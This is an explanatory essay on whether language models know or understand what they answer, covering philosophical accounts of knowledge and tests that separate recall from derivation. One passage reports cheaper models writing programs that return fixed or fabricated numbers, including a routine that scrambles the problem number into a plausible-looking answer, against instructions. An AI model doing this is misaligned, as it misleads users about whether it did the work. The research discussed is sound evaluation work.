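The other three accounts require more than a true belief that leads to other true beliefs. The most familiar is justified true belief. Fierro and colleagues count a model's belief as justified if training text plainly states the fact or if reasoning derives it from things already established. A model that recites the theorem probably qualifies in the first way, much like a pupil who read it in a textbook. The model that proves it qualifies in the second way, once somebody has checked the steps.

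If training text is enough to justify a model's answer, it also justifies the imaginary machine's, and the machine's sources are easier to trace than any real model's. That suggests the standard is too low. A pupil who reads a theorem in a book understands what it means and has some reason to trust the book, while the machine only matches strings.

Linda Zagzebski's account is stricter. She thinks knowledge comes from acts of intellectual virtue, in which a person aims at the truth and reaches it because of that aim. In her example, a judge follows an impeccable procedure but falls short of this standard, convicting the wrong man because somebody fabricated the evidence. If somebody then secretly puts the real killer in the convicted man's place, the judge sentences the right person, but only by accident. Fierro and colleagues translate her account into the condition that what causes a model's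 belief is "motivated only by truthfulness".

They admit that nobody knows how to test a model for this. One proposal is to trace a belief to its training text and show that the model can tell reliable text from unreliable text. A model that would have repeated a popular mistake as readily as the theorem would presumably fail this test. The model that proves the theorem has a better claim to know it, since it accepts the theorem because it follows from the steps of the proof. But developers train models to predict text and to produce answers that people rate highly, so it isn't clear that any model aims only at the truth. The imaginary machine clearly doesn't, because it picks at random among replies that somebody else thought sensible.

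Timothy Williamson thinks that nobody can define knowledge in terms of belief and justification, because knowledge is the more basic idea. For him, believing that a tree is a sequoia is roughly treating it as if one knew that it was. Fierro and colleagues translate his view rather loosely into the condition that a model "includes p in its knowledge bank", even though he holds that knowledge has no definition. If the bank is whatever the model asserts, then even its false assertions count as knowledge, and the researchers advise against using the word that way. The bank could instead be a separate component that stores known facts. Some researchers have added such components, but according to Fierro and colleagues, nobody had found one that a language model had developed on its own.

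Requiring a separate bank would also mean, surprisingly, that the model that proves the theorem each time would not know it beforehand, because the theorem isn't in the bank, while the model that can only recite it might. The imaginary machine has a bank of sorts, but not everything in it is true. The programmers will have included some nonsense, because nonsense is a sensible reply to somebody who asks for it.

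Fierro and colleagues don't apply their definitions to these three cases, and some of the verdicts below are debatable.

| Account | Recites the theorem, can't prove it | Proves it afresh | Looks it up in a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, with every consequence | No | No | No |
| True belief, with most relevant consequences | Yes, if it can use the theorem | Yes | Yes, if the list is long enough |
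| Justified true belief | Yes, if a textbook is enough | Yes, if the steps are sound | Yes, if a traceable source is enough |
| Intellectual virtue | Doubtful | Perhaps | No |
| Knowledge as primitive, with a separate bank | Yes, if the bank contains it | Not before the proof | Doubtful |

### What philosophers and computer scientists think

About half of the survey's 105 respondents were philosophers, and 36% were computer scientists. They rated a short statement of each account from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). The virtue account, which nobody knows how to test, got the most support, with 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists giving it a 4 or 5. Justified true belief got the same support from computer scientists but only 47% from philosophers, 34% of whom disagreed with it.

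Opinions differed more about true belief, which 52% of the computer scientists agreed with and 49% of the philosophers rejected. 60% of the philosophers disagreed with predictive success, as in Austin's account, while the computer scientists split 31% to 36%. Knowledge as primitive drew the most disagreement, with 84% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists against it.

These ratings warrant some caution. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists, and there were only about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists. The researchers didn't explain that the true-belief account requires believing every consequence, so people rated a much weaker version. They also suspect that the word "useful" in the statement about predictive success put some people off.

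Fierro and colleagues also asked in their survey whether language models have knowledge now. Among the philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. When asked whether models could have knowledge in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. The answers about existing models date from 2024, and respondents might well answer differently about today's models. Most people in both groups didn't object to non-human knowers in general, although that question could also cover animals.

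### Understanding as answering well enough

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding in a way that few people who agree with Block would accept. They are pragmatists, who think a concept has no meaning beyond its practical consequences. On their view, if an agent answers questions as well as something that understands the subject, looking inside it would reveal nothing more about whether it understands.

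They define a subject as a set of questions, each with some probability of coming up, and a rule that gives every answer a mark between 0 and 1, where 0 means the answer is ridiculous. An agent understands the subject if its average mark reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer, say less than once in a thousand questions. "I don't know" is a terrible answer to 1 + 1, but a good one to whether P equals NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. The set also includes natural rephrasings of each question, so that an agent can't pass by learning particular wordings.

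Since nobody can ask every question, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use random samples. Suppose a model answers 300 random questions about right-angled triangles without a mistake. A model that fails 1% of the time would do this with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and a model that fails more often would be even less likely to do it. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1% (the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%). This doesn't show that the model never fails, since a model that fails once in every 150 questions would still have about a 13% chance of answering all 300 correctly.

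The bound only covers questions from the same distribution as the test questions. Suppose all 300 questions were about triangles whose two short sides are whole numbers from 1 to 20. There are only 210 such pairs, so a model could pass with a table of 210 stored answers. Answering all 300 correctly would then not show how the model would do on a triangle with a side of 137.

Ruling out ridiculous answers takes many more questions than measuring the average mark. For a model to have a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, its rate of ridiculous answers has to be about 0.05% or lower. Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate that 1,000 answers with none ridiculous only show that the rate is below 0.3%, while 10,000 are enough to show that it meets the 0.05% target. Having people mark 10,000 answers at $10 each costs $100,000, and the developer has to pay again after retraining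 the model. Measuring the average mark is cheaper, since a model that averages 0.9 on 1,000 questions very probably has a true average of at least 0.875.

A model's explanations can reduce the number of questions a tester needs to ask. Suppose that half of a subject is multiplication and half is literature, and that a model gives a correct procedure for multiplying. The tester can credit it with the multiplication half and sample only from the literature half. Each literature question can then replace up to four questions drawn from the whole subject. This assumes that the model used the procedure and would use it every time, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham admit is optimistic. A model that had memorised the procedure as text could state it perfectly and still multiply some other way.

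They concluded that the language models of 2024 didn't understand any nontrivial subject, partly because the models gave too many ridiculous answers. That conclusion depends on how often those models failed, so newer models would need their own tests.

The imaginary machine would pass if its programmers had been thorough. Block would say that this refutes the definition, and pragmatists would presumably accept the result. The disagreement matters less in practice for real models, because no model can store a separate answer for every question in a large and varied subject. A model that does well on a random sample of those questions must have some method for answering questions whose answers it hasn't stored.

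### Whether models can have beliefs or reasons

Most of these accounts require belief, and it isn't obvious that models have beliefs. A textbook contains Pythagoras's theorem without knowing it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question in two. They think models have internal states that represent the world, but leave open whether models are disposed to act in the stable ways that beliefs and desires would explain.

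Some sceptics say that language models don't represent anything because they only memorise text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that whether this follows depends on what representation is. If an internal state only has to carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire, then a language model can represent a theorem it has memorised. If representing the world requires an internal model of it that can be used for reasoning, memorisation may not be enough. A language model that can both recite Pythagoras's theorem and apply it falls between these two cases.

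They also point out that networks don't only memorise. In an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, a network learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. At first it got all the training sums right and did badly on new ones, but with much more training it learned a general method and dropped the memorised answers. Another network learned the board game Othello, which has four possible opening moves. It was trained only on games that began with one of three of those moves, but it played just as well when a game began with the fourth. Both networks were small and did only one task, so the experiments show that training can produce a general method, but not how often a large language model has one.

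The case for belief is weaker, because a small change to the prompt can change a model's answer. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. Each conversation may be a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have stable beliefs but give different answers because it is trying to please different users. If the first reply is right, beliefs would belong to conversations and the model itself might have none, which is a problem for anyone who wants it to unlearn a fact. If the second is right, it is hard to find out what a model believes by asking it.

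*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites two results that support this caution. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that belief requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, so a single statement from a model isn't enough to show belief. Freedman and Toni found that the confidence models report in a claim doesn't obey basic rules of probability, such as the rule that someone who is 70% sure a claim is true should be 30% sure it is false.

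Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models lack full knowledge even when reliable. The argument resembles the sceptical one about forgotten proofs. Full knowledge requires access to one's grounds, so nobody can justify the existence of transfinite numbers, which measure infinite collections, without understanding the proof. Models pass on conclusions that people have already justified, but they don't have access to the reasons. Hila does allow them something like what Ernest Sosa calls animal knowledge, which comes from a reliable process and doesn't require awareness of grounds.

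Hila accepts that people don't fully know most of what they believe either, and says justification is spread across a community. Engineers rely on equations that others proved, and commuters who cross a bridge rely on the engineers. But people can judge whether their sources are reliable, and in their own fields they can check the reasons.

The argument works well against a model that only recites a theorem, but it is less convincing against one that proves the theorem, because the steps of the proof are the grounds for believing it. If the model can also find the mistake in a faulty proof, it is hard to say what access to the grounds it lacks. Hila would answer that the model must also be able to represent to itself the conditions under which it learned. That seems too much to ask, since plenty of people can prove a theorem and have little idea how they learned to reason.

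*The Polite Liar* (2025) takes a position between these. It denies that models have beliefs but still assesses their outputs as claims to knowledge. If a model with no tracking data tells someone that a package will arrive on Tuesday, the claim is unjustified whether or not the model believes anything. This standard is probably enough for a person deciding whether to rely on an answer, but it leaves open what would justify a model in stating a fact it can only recall, such as the capital of France. The best candidate seems to be a good record of recalling capitals correctly, which a reliabilist such as Goldman could accept as justification.

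## How can a test tell recall from derivation?

To test whether a model can derive an answer, testers usually change the question so that a stored answer no longer helps, as with the sum to 137, but keep the derivation about as hard. If the model's accuracy drops over many such changes, it may have been reciting some of the original answers.

A drop in score can also have other causes. The changed questions could be harder, ambiguous or wrong, and the grading program could fail to read answers in a new format. On a short test, luck alone can move a score by several points. A drop therefore doesn't prove recitation unless the tester has accounted for these causes, and many of the best-known experiments account for only some of them.

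A model that does well on the changed questions can evidently answer them without having stored the answers, but it may still have recited its answers to the original questions.

### New questions of the same kind

GSM8k is a public set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. It became a standard test of elementary mathematics, and its questions may well have been in a model's training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model.

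The worst-affected models scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both.

The researchers took several steps to rule out a difference in difficulty. Because models do worse with large numbers, the researchers discarded some of the new problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k. They also showed people four GSM8k problems and one new one, and offered a reward for finding the odd one out. People found it 21.83% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In another check, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new ones may be slightly easier. Two models trained on text from before GSM8k also did about equally well on both tests, although models that old solve few problems of either kind.

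Chance is also unlikely to explain the largest drops. For a model that gets about 80% right, the difference between two tests of this size has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points. A gap of 2 points could easily be chance, but 8 points is about five standard errors.

It is less clear that the affected models had stored particular GSM8k answers. Models usually give higher probability to text they have trained on, so for each model Zhang and colleagues calculated

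(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the x's are the successive pieces of a GSM8k example and c is its length in characters. Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models gave GSM8k high probabilities and showed almost no gap. One of the models with the largest gaps gave it fairly low ones. Developers can also inflate a score without training on the test itself, by training on very similar problems or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it.

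A drop also doesn't mean that a model can only recite. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. The leading models showed no gap, perhaps because their developers kept GSM8k out of the training data, or perhaps because the models had stored some of it but could solve such problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and it would be odd for a company to clean the training data of just one model.

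### Changed numbers

Putting new numbers into old problems takes less work than writing a thousand new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8k questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. The solution steps are the same in every version, so a model that works through them should do about equally well on all the versions.

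GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, scored 95.0% on the original questions and 94.9% on the new versions. Gemma2-9b-it, a much smaller model from Google, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. Models generally did better with new names than with new numbers. This could be because they had stored some of the answers, since a new name doesn't change the answer, or because the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues guarded against harder arithmetic by keeping the new numbers close to the original range. They also tested two of the models on plain addition and found them nearly perfect with numbers of up to four digits, which covers most of the answers.

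Luck is harder to rule out here than with GSM1k, because there were only 100 original questions, and a score of 87% on that many has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's original score as exact, which made the drops statistically significant for nearly every model. Ivanova and colleagues objected that the original score is also a sample. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they prefer their own assumptions, but they conceded that the drops aren't significant under Ivanova's.

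They suggest that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. GPT-4o's result gives this only limited support. It got 94.9% of 5,000 newly generated questions right, so it can't have stored all the answers. It could have stored a procedure for each type of question, but a test that keeps the procedure fixed can't show whether it did.

A better way to control for difficulty is to make the same kind of change to questions a model has probably trained on and to questions it probably hasn't. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides the numbers for such a comparison. It starts from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a public set of problems from American school competitions. Of these, 164 came from the part of MATH meant for training models, and the rest came from the part meant for testing them. Twelve doctoral students edited the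 problems, mostly by changing a number, so that the same method still worked but gave a different answer.

MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, gave these results:

| Where the problem came from | Original problems solved | Edited problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Training part of MATH | 32.3% | 7.3% |
| Test part of MATH | 5.2% | 7.8% |

If the edits had made the problems harder, the scores in both rows should have fallen. A score of 5.2% has little room to fall, so the second row is weaker evidence than it looks. But the model solved six times as many of the original training problems as of the original test problems, even though MATH gives them all the same difficulty rating. Nearly all of that advantage disappeared with the edits, and recitation is by far the best explanation. Stronger models showed no such pattern. For example, o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons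 before it answers, solved 94.3% of all the originals and 95.0% of the edited versions.

Later benchmarks vary the size of the change. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) mentions one with six levels of numerical change, meant to show how models handle numbers of different sizes. This helps tell recall from derivation because arithmetic difficulty should lower accuracy gradually as the numbers grow, while reliance on a stored answer should lower it at the first change, however small.

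### Changed conditions

A model that passes all these tests may still be reciting a method. To test for this, Huang and colleagues had the same students make a second small edit to each problem, this time so that the original method no longer worked.

In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three in a row, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. In the edited problem, the three present in a specific order, and the first presenter must have been sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore be the one in the middle, which is true in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic,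 treated the new condition as meaning just three people in a row and answered 1/12.

All 18 models did worse on these problems. o1-mini scored 78.5%, which is 16.5 points below its score on the edits that kept the method. The wording is nearly the same as before, but the problems are harder because the students were instructed to make ones that need deeper mathematics. So the drop by itself shows very little about recitation. Added difficulty can lower scores a great deal even when memorization plays no part. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added two more conditions to their school problems, Gemma2-9b-it's score fell from 79.1% to 41.8%.

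The wrong answers are more informative than the drop in accuracy. Because every edited problem has a new answer, a model that gives the old one has probably followed the old solution. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's wrong solutions to problems whose easier versions it had solved, and attributed 40% of them to memorisation. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 25%. With so few cases, the true rate for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, and someone had to judge each solution. Such errors are also unstable. In 20 further attempts at the table problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right half the time, and memorisation explained only 30% of its mistakes. It could evidently solve the problem but sometimes used the familiar solution instead.

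Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to questions. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On such questions, GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1%, and the score of o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%.

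The researchers think the models had learned to turn any number in a question into an operation. That seems right for the kiwi question, but some of the others are ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but a person, or a model that derives its answers, might reasonably assume that it was mentioned because it should be taken into account. A tester can avoid this problem by trying the questions on people first and keeping only those on which they agree.

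### Changed rules

A test can go further by keeping the question and changing the rules it relies on. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) does this for a range of tasks, including addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 57 and 36 in base 9, we start with 7 + 6, which makes one nine and four ones, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 5 + 3 + 1 makes exactly nine, which is written as 10, so the sum is 104. The procedure differs from ordinary addition only in when to carry, but hardly any of the sums in a model's training text will have been in base 9.

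Models did substantially worse under the unfamiliar rules, but usually well enough to show some general skill. Wu and colleagues added simple questions to check whether the models understood the new rules. For base 9, one can ask which number follows 8 (it is 10). A model that answers correctly and still gets the sums wrong understands the rule but has trouble applying it.

The model may still be deriving its base-10 sums rather than reciting them. It may have practised the base-10 routine many thousands of times and the base-9 routine hardly at all. People who understand base 9 also make more mistakes in it than in base 10. The wrong answers help here too. A model that gives 93 has added as usual and ignored the rule, since 93 isn't a number in base 9. If it gives 103, it has probably tried to follow the rule and slipped.

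### A score for memorisation

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie et al., 2024) uses a single score that combines accuracy with sensitivity to small changes in a problem. The problems are Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which every islander is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose A says that B is a knave, and B says that they are both knights. If B were a knight, both would be knights, and A's statement would be false, which is impossible for a knight. So B is a knave and A is a knight. If B's statement is changed to "A and I are of different kinds", the only consistent answer is that A is the knave and B the knight. A model that had stored the first answer and repeated it for the second puzzle would misidentify both islanders.

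The score is

memorisation = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

where consistency is the share of the solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and 54 of those 90 after the change. Its accuracy is 0.9, its consistency is 0.6, and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. In other words, it solved 36 of the 100 puzzles in their original form only. Multiplying by accuracy keeps a model that solves almost nothing from getting a high score just for being inconsistent.

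A model can score above zero without memorising anything. Suppose a model has stored no puzzles and has a 90% chance of solving any puzzle, changed or not. Its average score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With a 50% chance, the average rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even though the model still has nothing memorised. A score is therefore only meaningful when compared with a baseline. The 0.36 in the example is well above the 0.09 expected from a model with 90% accuracy and no memorisation. The best baseline is the same model's score on puzzles it didn't train on, which also accounts for any difference in difficulty between the original and changed versions.

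When Xie and colleagues trained models on the puzzles, the models came to solve those puzzles almost perfectly but often failed slightly changed versions, so they had memorised a good deal. The same training also made them better at puzzles they had never seen. Memorisation and the ability to solve new puzzles grew together, whereas in the small network that learned modular addition, the general method eventually replaced the stored answers. A high memorisation score is therefore poor evidence that a model can't derive answers.

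This approach is easy to stretch too far. Xie and colleagues treat high accuracy on familiar problems, with a sharp drop under slight changes, as a sign of memorisation. *Mirage of Mastery* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) applies this idea to models' assessments of their own abilities. Each model generated tasks that it labelled feasible, and a pipeline then swapped technical terms, translated the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and changed the numbers by about 15%. GPT-4o labelled 79% of the changed tasks infeasible. Kale and Nadadur attribute this to memorisation, but they changed several things at once and checked only a tenth of the results by hand. A model could reasonably label a task infeasible if the pipeline had garbled it. Testing each change separately would have shown which ones mattered.

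### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

A test can also leave the questions unchanged and compare a model's results on those it has probably met often with its results on those it has probably met rarely. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (Adikari and Herath, 2026) used 992 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs and that each have a single numerical answer. People discuss the early problems a lot online and the later ones much less.

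Adikari and Herath asked three inexpensive models to write a program for each problem and told them not to put in an answer they already knew. Even so, 2,913 of the 7,593 programs didn't calculate the value they returned. Adikari and Herath could compare 1,843 fixed numbers in the programs with published answers. Only 92 were correct, and 91 of those were for problems 1 to 345. The share of correct numbers was 44.3% for problems 1 to 100 and 0.1% from problem 401 onwards.

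This looks very much like a model recalling the well-known answers and making up the others. But the later problems are also harder, and a model can work out an easy answer before it writes the program. Project Euler's first problem, for example, asks for the sum of all the numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5, which a person can find on paper by using the formula n(n+1)/2 three times. Many of the other early problems need far more arithmetic, so recall probably explains most of the matches, but a model could have derived a few of them.

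Conversely, a model may have recited a program that really calculates its answer. With one of the two prompts, GPT-5.4 mini wrote 128 such programs, all for the first 200 problems, and about 91% of them returned the right answer. Solutions to the early problems have been public for years, so the model may have recited the programs, which then derived the answers. For 792 other problems, it wrote a routine that scrambled the problem's number into a plausible-looking answer, and none of those answers were right. Adikari and Herath ran each set-up once and tested no leading models, so the percentages apply only to these runs.

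Another way to test for exposure is to hide part of a question and see if the model can fill it in. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this with 513 questions from MMLU. In one version they told the model the correct option and asked for the exact wording of a wrong option they had hidden. In the other they hid a word of the question. They conclude that an average of 72.5% of questions across six models showed signs of memorisation.

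That figure is much too high to take at face value. Reddy and Karmakar compare the success rate for hidden words, 47.4%, with the chance of picking the right word at random from a whole vocabulary. But a fluent reader can often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and so can a language model that has never seen the question. Reproducing a wrong option word for word is much harder by inference, and the models did it 14.2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's results are also suspicious. It answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and it never filled in a hidden word exactly. Most likely, the marking program couldn't find the answers in its output. The obvious control is to run the same test on newly written questions that no model can have seen, and to count only the difference between the two success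 rates.

For benchmarks that are supposed to require a web search, a simple version of this test is to turn off the search tool. A model that still answers correctly has recalled the answer, inferred it from other things it knows, or guessed.

### Models that reproduce published findings

Researchers increasingly grade AI agents on whether they can reach conclusions that people have already published. Those conclusions may be in the agents' training data.

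Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data from 180 published studies and asked it to test a claim from each. It produced a usable result for 169 studies. It agreed with the original conclusion in 80% of these, and its estimate of the effect was within 0.05 of the published one in 24%, measured in Cohen's d (for two groups, the difference between their averages in standard deviations). Agreement with the conclusion is a weak test because the model could read the claim, including its direction, before it started, and a model that always agreed would have scored 100%. The size of the effect is a better test because the claim doesn't reveal it.

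To check for prior exposure, the researchers gave the model each paper's reference and claim, but no data, and asked what the paper had found. The model said it knew 14 of the 180 papers, but it gave no effect size within 0.2 of the published value, so it was probably not reciting the numbers. As Holtdirk and colleagues acknowledge, this is weaker evidence against subtler help, because a model that can't state a result may still have learned how to analyse the data. The prompt also told the model not to guess, so it may have left out results it only half remembered.

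Two of their other comparisons are evidence against copying and recitation. In the main experiment, the model had the whole paper and could have copied the results despite instructions not to. When it had only the abstract, it recovered the effect size almost as often, in 22% of studies. For some studies the original data weren't available, so the model used data from a later attempt to repeat the study. Its results were then further from the published ones, which we wouldn't expect if it were reciting them.

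An exposure check found much more in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, to work out what individual parts of a smaller language model do. One of its tasks was to explain how GPT-2 completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had already identified the parts involved, known as a circuit, and published an explanation of each. The agent ran its own experiments, and its explanations matched the published ones fairly well.

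Then the researchers asked Claude directly what it knew about the circuit. Without running any experiments, it listed the parts by layer and number and said what each did. It hadn't mentioned any of this while working as the agent. Most of its explanations in that role didn't use the original paper's terms, and some were wrong, so nothing in its output would have made a reader suspect that it was recalling the paper. GPT-5, which marked the explanations, also knew the circuit. On another task, Claude showed no sign of having memorised the published result but still guessed something close to it.

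Knowing the answer doesn't mean that the agent used it. To find out, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of the agent's experiments. They shuffled each result, mixed the shuffled version with the original, and gave the agent

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

If the agent were reciting, it should do well even when α is 1 and the evidence is worthless. But its accuracy fell substantially once α was above 0.7, so it was relying heavily on the experiments. Below that level, its accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because its memory made up for what the noise had hidden.

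This design keeps the question and the stored answer the same but takes away the means of deriving the answer, so it bears directly on whether a model used what it had stored. Changing the question mostly leaves that open. The objection about difficulty hardly applies here, because worse evidence makes the task harder only for an agent that uses the evidence.

Haklay and colleagues also suggest a way to assess explanations without relying on the published ones. If two parts of a network do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the network's output about the same. The original papers' groupings of parts did much better on this test than random groupings. A measurement like this can confirm a claim whether or not the model had read it, but it can't show how the model arrived at the claim.

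### Unpublished and unsolved problems

The most direct way to exclude a stored answer is to use a problem whose answer nobody has published. GSM1k did this with school problems, and mathematicians can do it with theorems they have proved but not yet released. The answers have to stay private, which is difficult when testing a company's model means sending the company the questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a few extra problems that they never sent to anyone. If a later model does much better on the problems they sent than on the ones they kept, the sent problems have probably leaked.

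An unsolved problem has no answer that a model could have memorized. But a problem listed as unsolved may already have a published solution that few people noticed, so the tester still has to search the literature. Marking is also harder, because without an answer key, an expert has to check the proof or the model has to write it in a form that a computer can verify.

Neither kind of problem stops a model from using remembered methods. A model that solves one may have combined a standard technique with a known theorem, both remembered from training. I don't think this counts against the model. Mathematicians work the same way, and a test that ruled out remembered methods would rule out nearly all derivation. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, which doesn't require the steps to be new.

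Problems also vary widely in how much a model must add to what it remembers. An unpublished exercise may differ from many published ones only in its numbers, like most of the edits that left o1-mini's score unchanged. Another may look just as routine but not yield to the usual method, like the second version of the table problem. So it helps if the tester identifies the closest published problem and explains why its solution isn't enough to solve the new one. Failures are harder to interpret. If a model can't solve a problem that every mathematician who tried it has failed to solve, that is no evidence that it recited its other answers, because a model that derived all of them could fail too.

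## What do a model's internals and training data show about where an answer came from?

A model that writes out a correct derivation may still be reciting. The derivation may be in its training data, which surely includes the usual argument for the sum from 1 to 100. That argument pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, making fifty pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. The model may also have recalled the answer first and then written steps that lead to it. Checking the steps shows whether they support the answer, but not whether the model needed them to reach it.

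Researchers have therefore looked for evidence beyond what the model writes by tracing answers back to training documents and by examining or altering its internal calculations.

### Tracing an answer to training documents

The most direct way to find out whether an answer depends on a document is to remove the document, train the model again and see if the answer becomes less likely. Doing this for every document would take far too many training runs, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function. It asks what would happen if training gave a document x slightly more weight:

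influence of x on the answer = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here f is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the answer, L(x) is the model's error in predicting the document, and ∇ is the rate at which a quantity changes with each of the model's weights. H describes how the total training error curves around the trained weights. −H⁻¹ · ∇L(x) estimates how the weights would move if the document counted for more, and multiplying by ∇f gives the effect of that move on the answer. An influence of 1 means the document multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7. For a model with billions of weights, H is too large to calculate, so it must be approximated too.

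Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million pre-training passages by their influence on each model's responses to 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions asked the models to work out expressions like (7 − 4) × 7, find the slope of a line or solve a simple equation, and the models wrote out their steps.

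For the smaller model, the 500 most influential passages contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The researchers counted a mathematical answer as present even if its steps were in separate passages, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. They also found answers to individual steps further down the ranking for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the models had seen those results but didn't seem to rely on them much. For slopes and equations they found only three such steps, so the low figures are less informative for those questions.

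The passages that ranked highly often explained a method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 passages included some that showed how to calculate a slope, such as JavaScript code that finds the equation of a line. A passage that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different passages. Some of the overlap between slope questions came from the way the steps were laid out, but the overlap mostly disappeared when Ruis and colleagues tried similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning.

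Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving answers. Their evidence is good for the two groups of questions but much weaker for any single answer. The larger model's top passages lacked the answer to 70% of the factual questions, but that doesn't show that the model derived those facts. Some of those answers may have been missing because the factual questions were chosen so that each model got half of them wrong. The 5 million passages were also only a sample of the pre-training text, and the analysis ignored later fine-tuning, so a worked solution elsewhere in the data could have mattered more than any passage in the ranking. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because a model shouldn't need rare documents to learn to subtract and multiply small numbers.

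Later work has extended these ideas more than it has checked the original result. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) uses influence functions to find which fine-tuning examples most improve a model's mathematics and programming. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models first on abstract, structured data made them learn better from ordinary text, code or mathematics later. This supports the idea that models can learn procedures separately from facts, but it doesn't trace any particular answer back to its training data.

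The estimates also need checking. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), simple word matching finds the source of a fact better than gradient-based methods, such as influence functions, on some benchmarks and worse on others. The paper tests attribution with invented facts because a model can only have learned them from the documents that state them. A similar test for calculating slopes would be much harder to build, since thousands of documents could have taught the method.

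### Getting from Dallas to Austin

Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have stored Austin as the ending of sentences like this one, or it could have recalled that Dallas is in Texas and then that Austin is the capital of Texas. Both would produce the same output, so in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from their employer, Anthropic.

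Researchers trained a separate network to imitate parts of a language model using 30 million "features", many of which become active for a recognisable idea, such as Texas. They then traced which features strengthened which others as the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path went from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. The model also seemed to have a shortcut that led to Austin without going through Texas.

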